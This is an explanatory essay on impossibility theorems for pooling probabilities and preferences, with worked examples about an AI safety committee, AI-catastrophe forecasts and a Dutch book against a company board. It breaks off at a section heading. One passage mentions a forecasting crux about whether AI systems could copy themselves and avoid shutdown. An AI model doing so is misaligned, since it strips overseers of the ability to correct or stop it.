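# Impossibility theorems for pooling probabilities and preferences, and what they mean for group decisions on AI risk

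## What a group combines when it decides under uncertainty

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one set of probabilities for the group. Preference aggregation combines their rankings of possible actions into one ranking. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked on both problems since the middle of the twentieth century, and many of their results show that conditions that seem reasonable individually cannot all be met at once. These results matter to any group that has to act while its members disagree about the facts, about what they want, or about both. People who make decisions about advanced AI disagree both about how likely a catastrophe is and about how bad a delay or a disaster would be.

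*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) begins with three epidemiologists who put the chance that the world will eradicate polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Someone might want to combine these into a single number to give a policymaker a summary, to check the group's collective record over the years, or to decide what the three should do as a committee. There is no reason to expect one method to serve all three purposes.

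### Credence, utility and expected utility

Suppose a grid operator has bought an AI system to balance the load on a national power network. The operator's safety committee can switch the system on now or test it for another year. Ruth, a member of the committee, thinks there is a 5% chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would cause a long blackout. That 5% is her credence, a probability that measures how strongly she believes a claim. A utility is a number for how good an outcome would be. Ruth assigns 100 to a working system, −400 to a blackout and 40 to another year of testing, whatever the tests find.

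The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For Ruth, switching on has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−400) = 75, compared with 40 for testing, so she wants to switch on. She would change her mind if her credence in a flaw rose above 12%.

Daniel, her colleague, thinks a flaw far more likely but a blackout far less terrible.

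| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the system has the flaw | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Utility of a working system | 100 | 100 |
| Utility of a blackout | −400 | −100 |
| Utility of another year of testing | 40 | 40 |
| Expected utility of switching on | 75 | 20 |

Daniel wants to test.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain the standard way to find utilities. If you like bananas most and coconuts least, your utility for a strawberry is the chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise) that would make you indifferent between the gamble and the strawberry. In the same way, Ruth is indifferent between a year of testing and a gamble with an 88% chance of a working system and a 12% chance of a blackout. That puts testing 88% of the way up from −400 to 100, which is 40. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they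 are for temperature, so Ruth could triple all her utilities or add seven to each without changing any of her choices.

Economists distinguish risk, where everyone can know the same odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where people rely on their own estimates, as in betting on a horse race (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among uncertain options obey seven axioms chooses as if she had a utility function and exactly one probability for each event. Such a person can treat uncertainty like risk when deciding alone. But the axioms don't require two people to have the same probabilities, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which a group could estimate them.

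### Probabilities, utilities or verdicts

The committee can combine its members' credences, their utilities, or just the verdicts these lead to, for instance by a vote. Here the vote is one for and one against, so the chair has to break the tie.

Groups can also do the calculation in two orders. Ex ante aggregation combines the members' rankings of uncertain options directly. Ex post aggregation combines the members' utilities for outcomes and then applies one probability chosen for the group. The order changes the decision even in this small case, if Ruth's and Daniel's utility scales are comparable enough to average. Ex ante, the committee averages their expected utilities for switching on, 75 and 20, and gets 47.5. Testing has an expected utility of 40, so the committee switches on. Ex post, the committee first needs a group credence in a blackout, and a plain average gives 0.225. The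 average utility of a blackout is −250, so switching on has an expected utility of 0.775 × 100 + 0.225 × (−250), or about 21, and the committee tests.

Ruth causes the reversal because she dreads a blackout most and thinks it least likely. The ex ante sum weights her −400 by her own probability of one in twenty, while the ex post sum weights it by the group's probability, which is more than four times as high.

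Mongin and Pivato report a classic objection to the ex ante method. People have a good claim to the last word on their own values, which are neither correct nor incorrect. But someone with better evidence can dispute their probabilities, so it seems odd to give each member the last word on the facts. Mongin and Pivato also report an objection to the ex post method, which they credit to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. An outcome in one description is a gamble in a finer one. "A blackout" is a single entry in the table above, but it could last two days or two weeks, and the hospital generators might or might not hold. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse constructed a case in which a group that works ex post keeps switching between two options as it refines its outcomes.

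### The Pareto principle

Whatever a group combines, most people would accept that it must prefer one option to another if every member does. This is the weak Pareto principle. The strong version requires the group to be indifferent between two options if every member is, and to prefer the first if at least one member does and nobody prefers the second. Suppose the committee considers switching the system on with engineers standing by to take over by hand. If Ruth and Daniel both prefer this to a year of testing, the weak version requires the committee to prefer it too. If Ruth prefers it and Daniel is indifferent, only the strong version does.

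The principle can apply to outcomes that are certain or to options whose results are uncertain. Here it means the version for uncertain options unless stated otherwise. That version is more demanding because it also covers certain outcomes, which are just options that end the same way whatever happens.

The Pareto principle seems hard to reject at first. Democratic politics has trouble with disagreement but apparently not with agreement, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, grants that on this reading the principle seems "basic and unexceptionable". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk treat it as a statement of ethical individualism, the view that what is better overall depends only on what is better for individuals, with no separate interests for a state or a culture. If a board overrules a choice that all its members favour, it is unclear on whose behalf it is acting.

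Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, thought the Pareto principle gets its appeal from its resemblance to ideas about democratic choice and welfare. But people don't always vote for what they prefer, and an electorate can unanimously choose a candidate whom some voters rank last if those voters are voting tactically. Giving everyone what they prefer also need not make everyone better off, since a smoker may prefer to go on smoking though stopping would be better for him. Once the principle is separated from these ideas, Mongin argued, a shared preference in itself gives the group no reason to act. The justification has to come from the reasons behind the preference, which in a choice under uncertainty are probabilities and utilities. People can reach the same preference from opposed beliefs and opposed values, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

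The phrase "better for everyone" raises a different worry. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how the person is described. Suppose a new system will certainly cut off one of two towns, whichever has the older substation, and nobody knows which that is. Each town has an even chance of being cut off when identified by name, but is certain to be cut off when identified as "the town with the older substation". Mahtani concludes that the ex ante Pareto principle gives inconsistent results unless we limit which descriptions are acceptable.

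### Harsanyi's theorem

Together with expected utility, the Pareto principle tightly restricts how a group can combine its members' values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group whose members all rank uncertain options by expected utility, using the same probabilities. He assumed that the group also ranks options by expected utility, as if it were a single rational person. Economists routinely treat households, firms and governments this way, as Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. Harsanyi proved that if such a group respects its members' unanimous preferences, as the Pareto principle requires, its utility for any outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

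Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Someone tosses a fair coin. Under one arrangement, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry if the coin lands heads, and both get a coconut if it lands tails. Under another, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut if it lands heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry if it lands tails.

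Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both arrangements. Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Neither has any reason to care which they get, so by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. Write G for the group's utility and set G at zero when both get coconuts. Since the group goes by expected utility, and each result has a probability of one half,

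½ G(apple, strawberry) = ½ G(apple, coconut) + ½ G(coconut, strawberry).

Multiplying by two shows that the group's utility for giving both people something good is the sum of its utilities for giving it to each alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, unanimity means that the group must follow Ann's preferences, so its utility is hers times a constant, which is her weight. The same is true for Bob, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

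The significance of this result is disputed. Harsanyi took it as a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities obtained from gambles carry information about attitudes to risk and need not measure how well off anyone is. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, arguing that Sen's objection shows these utilities might not measure well-being, but that a further argument is needed to show that they don't.

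A more practical difficulty is that the theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose Ruth and Daniel talk it over and settle on a shared credence of 0.2 in the flaw. They now swap sides, so that Ruth wants to test and Daniel wants to switch on. Switching on has an expected utility of 0 for Ruth and 60 for Daniel. With equal weights, switching on totals 60 and testing totals 80, so the committee tests. But Daniel's scale has no natural unit, and tripling his numbers changes none of his choices. The totals then become 180 for switching on and 160 for testing, so the committee switches on. Even when its members agree on the facts, the committee must still decide how much each person's utilities count, and it needs some independent basis for comparing them.

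Harsanyi's result depends on members sharing the same probabilities. In the coin toss, Bob gets his strawberry on heads under one arrangement and on tails under the other, so he is indifferent only if he thinks heads and tails are equally likely. If he suspects the coin is biased, the proof fails. In 1995, Mongin published the general result that when members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, a group cannot in general rank options by expected utility and also satisfy the Pareto principle. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call this his most celebrated result in the field. The exceptions are dictatorships, in which the group's beliefs or values always match one member's, and the strong version of the principle rules out even those. If members share their utilities and differ only in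 their probabilities, the group can meet both conditions by averaging the probabilities.

### What an impossibility theorem settles

Mongin's result is an impossibility theorem, a proof that no rule satisfies every condition on a list. Such theorems come from writing down the conditions a good rule should meet (the axioms) and working out which rules meet them all. Dietrich and List (2014) describe this method for probabilities in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. If exactly one rule meets all the axioms, the search is over. If several do, one can add conditions. If none does, at least one condition has to be dropped.

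The proof does not establish which condition to give up. That choice depends on arguments about the conditions themselves, which people weigh differently. According to Mongin, most writers on his theorem keep expected utility for the group and give up the Pareto principle because they think a group ought to be rational. He agreed with giving up the principle but objected to this argument, because it makes the case against the principle only as good as the case for treating a group like a rational person.

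The economist Peter Diamond criticized that case with an example in which only one of two people can have a benefit. One option is to give it to the first person, and the other is to toss a coin for it. The sum of expected utilities is the same either way, so a group that ranks options by that sum must be indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was plainly better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and he concluded that expected utility is the wrong standard for a society.

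However, giving up expected utility is not enough to escape Mongin's result. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if the group is only required to prefer an option whose result is better however the uncertainty resolves. This condition is much weaker than expected utility, and few people would want to abandon it.

What a group should give up depends partly on what it wants the combined opinion for. Dietrich and List distinguish an epistemic aim, that the group's probabilities should reflect the evidence and come as close to the truth as possible, from a procedural aim, that they should represent the members' opinions fairly. In their example, three climate experts put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Equal treatment suggests a group probability of 0.5. If the expert who said 0.3 is the most competent and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for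 each of the others, the weighted average is 0.42. Dietrich and List also ask whether the members should adopt the group's probability as their own or use it only when they act for the group, and whether they formed their opinions on the same information.

A regulator that asks a panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe wants an accurate estimate, and can reject the panel's number if the evidence is against it. If a company's charter gives its directors equal votes, each director can claim equal weight in the company's decisions, even if one of them forecasts much better than the others.

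## Two estimates of AI catastrophe and the number that represents both

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI to discuss them for eight weeks. At the end, the half who were "concerned" had a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other half, the "skeptics", had a median of 0.12%. One standard way of averaging these two numbers gives 10.1% and another gives 1.7%, so anyone who wants a single figure has to choose a rule first.

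### What eight weeks of argument changed

The study followed a 2022 tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

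Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions in the follow-up, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited nine superforecasters and two domain experts whose estimates in the tournament were below 1%. For the other side, they recruited AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

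The participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100.

Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on this, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI, so even this small change did not come mainly from the debate. One of the best cruxes was whether a testing organization would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap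 between a skeptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected it by 2450. The skeptics put the chance that AI will cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, not far from the concerned group's 40%.

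The institute has since set up a larger and more regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, far less than in the 2023 study. In 2026, panelists forecast a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is much less severe than the outcome in the 2023 study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios:

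| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That article introduced a dashboard of forecasts made by several AI models instead of experts. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the models' forecasts for a catastrophe of this size are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

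Superforecasters are sometimes more worried about AI than experts are. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. They also expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050, if it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

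### Two ways to average

Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average. If members 1 to n give an event A the probabilities P₁(A) to Pₙ(A), the group's probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or more and add up to one. With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give 10.06%.

Geometric pooling starts from the separate outcomes, which exclude each other and cover every possibility. For each outcome ω, it multiplies the members' probabilities together after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales:

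P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ.

The constant c makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. With two members and equal weights, each weight is one half, so the formula takes the square root of the product of the members' probabilities. This gives √(0.2 × 0.0012) = 0.0155 for a catastrophe and √(0.8 × 0.9988) = 0.894 for no catastrophe. These add up to 0.909, so the pooled probability of a catastrophe is 0.0155 / 0.909, or 1.7%.

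When there are only two outcomes, this is the same as the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The concerned group's odds are 0.25 and the skeptics' are about 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, or 1.7% as a probability.

Suppose a government had to approve or refuse a single program that carried all of this risk, and assigned a utility of 1 to a successful program, 0 to refusal and −19 to a catastrophe. Approval would have positive expected utility only if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%. At 1.7%, the expected utility is about 0.66 and the government approves. At 10.1%, it is about −1.02 and the government refuses. The two estimates lead to opposite decisions for any program whose highest acceptable risk lies between 1.7% and 10.1%.

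If the highest acceptable risk is much lower, the choice of rule makes no difference. One of the skeptics in the study thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

The two rules respond to different changes in opinion. If the skeptics' figure had been ten times as high, 1.2% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have risen only from 10.1% to 10.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would have tripled to 5.2%. Lowering one member's estimate from one in a hundred to one in a million barely changes the arithmetic mean but greatly reduces the geometric mean of odds. If one member gives a catastrophe zero probability, the geometric rule makes the group's probability zero too.

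Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's final forecast, and the forecasts show how much a few people can matter. Two skeptics gave final forecasts of one in a million.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 participants | 11.9% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Without the two at one in a million | 13.1% | 3.0% | 5.7% |

One of those two had been unsure how many zeros to use and admitted to using "very little in the way of logic" in the final revision. Each zero that one participant adds lowers the group's geometric mean of the odds by about 10%. The most worried participant's estimate of 55% contributes 2.5 of the 11.9 percentage points in the arithmetic mean.

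The pooled estimate also depends on the weights. The researchers chose to recruit eleven people on each side, so the even split isn't evidence of how informed opinion divides. If the concerned group's 20% had a weight of only one quarter, linear pooling would give 5.1% and geometric pooling about 0.45%.

### Why surveys report medians, and what goes wrong

Surveys usually report the median, the estimate with as many people above it as below. It limits the influence of extreme answers and of mistakes, such as one skeptic's misplaced decimal point. But if a group takes the median separately for each possible outcome, the medians might not add up to 100%, as probabilities must.

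Suppose three experts are considering whether a new AI system will fail safely, fail dangerously or work. Each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the others, so the median estimate for every outcome is 10%. If the group adopts the medians, its probabilities add up to 30%, even though one of the three outcomes must happen. A bookmaker who used them to price bets that pay $100 would collect $30 for one bet on each outcome and always pay out $100.

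Something similar happened in the 2023 study, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to divide their probabilities among eleven possible futures, such as extinction by accident, widespread well-being with powerful AI, or no powerful AI at all. One of the eleven was "other", so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The published medians add up to about 92% for the concerned group and 78% for the skeptics. Missing answers might account for part of the shortfall, but medians can add up to less than 100% even if every participant's answers add up to exactly 100%.

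The choice between mean and median also changes what people take from the best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the project AI Impacts. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The mean estimate of the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 16.2%, and the median was 5%. When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the figures were 14.4% and 5%.

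The means are higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay the same even if everyone above 5% became nearly certain of disaster. The median is the right number for a journalist describing a typical researcher, but it leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs to know about the most worried researchers.

In a third version of the question, the specified cause was human inability to control advanced AI, and the mean and median answers rose to 19.4% and 10%, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different respondents saw different versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently influenced the answers, and no pooling rule can correct that.

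### The theorem that forces linear pooling

Geometric pooling avoids the problem with medians because its last step makes the probabilities add up to one. But that step also makes the group's probability of catastrophe depend on how people describe the futures without a catastrophe.

Suppose someone divides "no catastrophe" into a future in which AI transforms the economy and one in which it remains an ordinary technology. The concerned side gives these 70% and 10%, and the skeptics give them 10% and 89.88%, with neither side changing its estimate of a catastrophe.

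| | Concerned | Skeptics | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| AI transforms the economy | 70% | 10% | 40% | 45.6% |
| AI remains an ordinary technology | 10% | 89.88% | 49.9% | 51.7% |

The geometric estimate of a catastrophe rises from 1.7% to 2.7%. Because the two sides also disagree about the safe futures, the geometric averages for those futures are low, and the catastrophe gets a larger share when the averages are rescaled to add up to 100%. A chair could therefore raise or lower the estimate by choosing how to divide the possibilities.

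Linear pooling gives 10.1% in both cases because it satisfies what Dietrich and List call eventwise independence, which means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. McConway proved in 1981 that a pooling rule has this property exactly when adding or removing other events from the agenda never changes the result. The property is convenient because it lets a panel settle one question at a time.

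A second condition, unanimity preservation, requires the group to adopt its members' probabilities if they all agree on every one. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes and members can hold any consistent probabilities, only linear pooling satisfies both conditions.

The proof relies mainly on probabilities being additive. If A, B and C are mutually exclusive outcomes, the group's probability for "A or B" must equal its probability for A plus its probability for B. Now suppose every member gives B a probability of zero. If they also agreed about everything else, unanimity preservation would require the group to give B zero. Under eventwise independence, the group's probability for B depends only on the members' probabilities for B, so the group must give B zero even if they disagree about other outcomes.

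When everyone gives B zero, each member's probability for "A or B" is the same as for A, and so is the group's. The group must therefore treat "A or B" in the same way as A. If everyone gives A zero instead, the same reasoning shows that it must treat "A or B" in the same way as B. So the group has to use one formula for every event. Call this formula D, and write x for the list of the members' probabilities for A and y for the list of their probabilities for B. Then

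D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

If every member halves their probability for an event, the group's probability must halve too. Since the group's probabilities must also stay between zero and one, D can only multiply each member's probability by a fixed number and add up the results. These numbers, which are the weights in linear pooling, can't be negative, and they add up to one because the group must be certain when every member is certain.

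The argument fails with only two outcomes, because A and B already cover every possibility. The geometric mean of odds satisfies both conditions when the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but not when the group considers a third.

The theorem also rules out giving people different weights for different events, which a panel might want to do so that it can rely on safety researchers for the chance of a catastrophe and on economists for the rest. If the concerned side in the table above gets a weight of 0.8 for catastrophe and the two sides get equal weights for everything else, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 16% and the three probabilities add up to 106%. Dietrich and List point out that the total is guaranteed to be 100% only if each person's weight is the same for every event.

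### Reasons to reject eventwise independence

Dietrich and List doubt that eventwise independence is reasonable for every event. The probability of "snow or wind" depends on the probability of snow and the probability of wind, and a group could reasonably look at both. Eventwise independence allows the group to use only its members' probabilities for the combined event.

Linear pooling can also create connections between events that none of the members believe in. Suppose two officials agree that the passage of a safety law and the opening of a chip factory are unrelated. One gives each event 80%, and therefore gives 64% to both happening. The other gives each event 20%, and therefore gives 4% to both happening. The averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both. If the group hears that the law has passed, it should raise its probability that the factory will open from 50% to 68%, although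 both officials think the news is irrelevant.

Geometric pooling gives the right result in this case but doesn't preserve some other shared judgments that two events are unrelated. Dietrich and List don't think a group must always preserve them, because two people can happen to judge events unrelated without any insight into what causes them.

They also argue that linear pooling has a good procedural justification but not a good epistemic one, because it can make poor use of the information behind the members' opinions. Its result can depend on whether members learn something before or after they pool. Neither kind of averaging lets a group become more confident than all its members when each has separate evidence for the same conclusion.

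### "Dissolving AI Risk"

One person can also be uncertain between several probabilities and want a single number for a decision. *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum, models an AI catastrophe as a chain of steps. It uses a range of estimates for each step instead of one probability, and simulates the results. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1.6%, assuming that advanced AI is built.

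The choice of average matters a lot even in a small version of such a model. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The chance of both happening is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. The median is 9%, the geometric mean of odds gives 12.5% and the arithmetic mean is 25%. Most of the risk comes from the one case in four where both steps are likely.

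Critics of the essay objected that someone who is uncertain in this way should bet on the arithmetic mean, and in this example they are clearly right. Each step has an average chance of 50% and the steps are independent, so the chance of both is 25%. An insurer who covered many separate risks of this kind and set premiums as if the chance were 12.5% would pay out on about 25% of them and lose money.

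The panel's forecasts for different speeds of AI progress work in the same way. Suppose someone accepts forecasts of 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks that slow and rapid progress are equally likely and the only possibilities. By the laws of probability, her overall forecast must be 6%. The geometric mean of odds would give 4.5%.

If a group thinks that either the concerned side's or the skeptics' model of the world is correct, with an even chance of each, it should say 10.1%. But it might think that both sides are estimating the same odds with errors, one side multiplying the true odds by about 14 and the other dividing them by about 14. Then the errors cancel when the group takes the geometric mean of the two odds, and 1.7% is the better estimate.

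It is unclear which description fits the 2023 study. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other species when humans arrived. These sound more like two models of the world than errors in measuring one quantity, which favors the arithmetic mean. But nobody has shown that the two models are equally likely to be right, and the study couldn't have shown it.

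### Which rule forecasts best

Combining forecasts clearly helps on questions that have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. It was probably a little better than a simple rule that predicted no change, but no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

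Those results don't compare the arithmetic and geometric means. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared them in 2014, in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, using forecasts of geopolitical events. They found that averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is geometric pooling, and then moving the result further from 50% beat a plain average of the probabilities. This is good evidence for geometric pooling on questions about the next few months or years, where many forecasters have part of the relevant information. For the two estimates of AI catastrophe, the same adjustment would lower the group's figure below 1.7%.

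This evidence is much harder to apply to rare disasters. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, gives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.02 for a forecast of 1.7% and 0.11 for 10.1%. If it does, the penalties are 4.07 and 2.30. Compared with the 10.1% forecast, the geometric forecast of 1.7% therefore gains a little each time nothing happens and loses about twenty times as much when a catastrophe does. Over many questions like this one, it would score better if the catastrophe happened less than about once in 21 times. To tell which rule was better, a group would need a good idea of how often such disasters happen, which is what it was trying to estimate.

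One event that the tournament's forecasters thought unlikely has already happened. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%, so pooling with either rule would still have made the result look unlikely.

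Across four questions about AI progress, including this one, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts assigned 24.6%. This is only a weak reason to give the experts more weight on AI risk, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The institute concluded that short-run results so far offer little evidence about whose long-term estimates to trust.

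*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, argues that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI don't come from a validated method, and that people take them too seriously because other published probabilities usually come from one. If that is right, 10.06%, the average of 20% and 0.12%, is an average of two guesses, and its second decimal place is meaningless.

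But a government that refuses to use any number still has to approve or reject the program, and either choice implies something about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. It can at least calculate the highest risk it would accept and check whether the two rules put the group's estimate on opposite sides of that limit. They did in the example above because the limit was 5%. If the limit were 0.5%, the government would reject the program under either rule.

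## A company board whose averaged beliefs lose money for certain

A group that averages its members' credences can also make decisions that lose money for certain if it learns something between them. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) showed this in *Groupthink* with Acme Corp, an imaginary company whose board members all want to maximize its expected profit and disagree only about probabilities.

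Acme can invest in an anvil factory and in a balloon factory. Half the board thinks anvils have a 2/3 chance of success and balloons a 1/3 chance. The other half thinks the reverse. Everyone agrees that one factory's success has no bearing on the other's. Since the members have an equal say, they set the board's credence in any claim to the plain average of theirs. Each factory would earn $10,000 if it succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. The board's credence in each factory's success is 1/2, so each investment has an expected loss of $500 and the board turns both down.

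### The stockbroker's bets

A stockbroker then offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the factories succeeds. The anvil optimists think the chance that anvils succeed and balloons fail is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance of the reverse is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. That gives the bet a 5/9 chance of paying. The balloon optimists swap the two chances and also get 5/9. The average is 5/9, so the board expects a payment of about $20,560 and buys the bet.

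A year later the anvil factory fails, but nobody knows yet whether the balloon factory will. The bet will now pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a hedge that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. Nobody has changed their mind about balloons, so the average credence that the balloon factory will fail is 1/2 and the expected payment is $18,500. The board buys the hedge too.

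If anvils had succeeded, the opening bet would have paid out only if balloons failed, and the stockbroker would have sold the board a hedge on balloons succeeding for the same $18,000. The board pays $38,000 in every case.

| Anvils | Balloons | Opening bet pays | Hedge pays | Acme's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeed | $37,000 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Fail | Fail | 0 | $37,000 | −$1,000 |
| Succeed | Fail | $37,000 | 0 | −$1,000 |
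| Succeed | Succeed | 0 | $37,000 | −$1,000 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Each bet looks favorable to the person accepting it, but together the bets lose money whatever happens. Even if the stockbroker explained the whole plan in advance, the averaging rule would still commit the board to buying.

The board buys the hedge whether anvils succeed or fail, which guarantees a loss, but no member would do so alone. Suppose an anvil optimist buys the opening bet with her own money. If anvils fail, she will buy the hedge and accept a loss of $1,000, which is sensible because her bet now has only a 1/3 chance of paying. If anvils succeed, she will refuse the hedge because her bet has a 2/3 chance of paying.

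### Why the order matters

Conditionalization, the standard way to update on evidence, means dropping the outcomes that the evidence rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. If the board had updated its averaged credences this way, it would have refused the hedge.

| | Anvil optimists | Balloon optimists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/18 |
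| Only anvils succeed | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/18 |
| Only balloons succeed | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/18 |
| Both fail | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/18 |

When anvils fail, only the last two rows are still possible. Their averaged probabilities are in the ratio 5 to 4, so updating the average puts the chance that balloons fail at 4/9 and makes the hedge worth only about $16,440. The board instead let its members update first and then averaged their new probabilities, which gave 1/2.

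The difference comes from the weights. Suppose two people have credences P and Q, with weights w and 1 − w, and learn that E is true. If they average first and then update, the group's credence in another claim X is

[w P(E) P(X|E) + (1 − w) Q(E) Q(X|E)] / [w P(E) + (1 − w) Q(E)],

where P(X|E) is the credence in X that the first person has after learning E. This is still an average of the two updated credences, but it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to E. The balloon optimists had given the failure of anvils a probability of 2/3, twice as much as the anvil optimists, so their view of balloons now counts twice as much. If the members update first and then average, the weights go back to one half each.

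Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. For two people, averaging their credences before they learn E gives the same credence in X as averaging afterwards only if one person has all the weight, they agreed on how likely E was, or they agreed on how likely X was given E. The Acme blocs disagreed about both anvils and balloons.

Averaging is safe when the group learns only claims to which everyone had already given the same probability. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consensus in Motion* that the group then ends up with the same probabilities whether it averages before or after updating. In their example, three people all think there is a 70% chance that an aging population is straining the health and pension systems, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the strain is real, the group's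 probability that the country needs the policies is 2/3 in either order. A group can't use this approach when its members disagree about how probable the evidence is. People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about how likely the next warning sign is.

### No fair rule can take each claim separately

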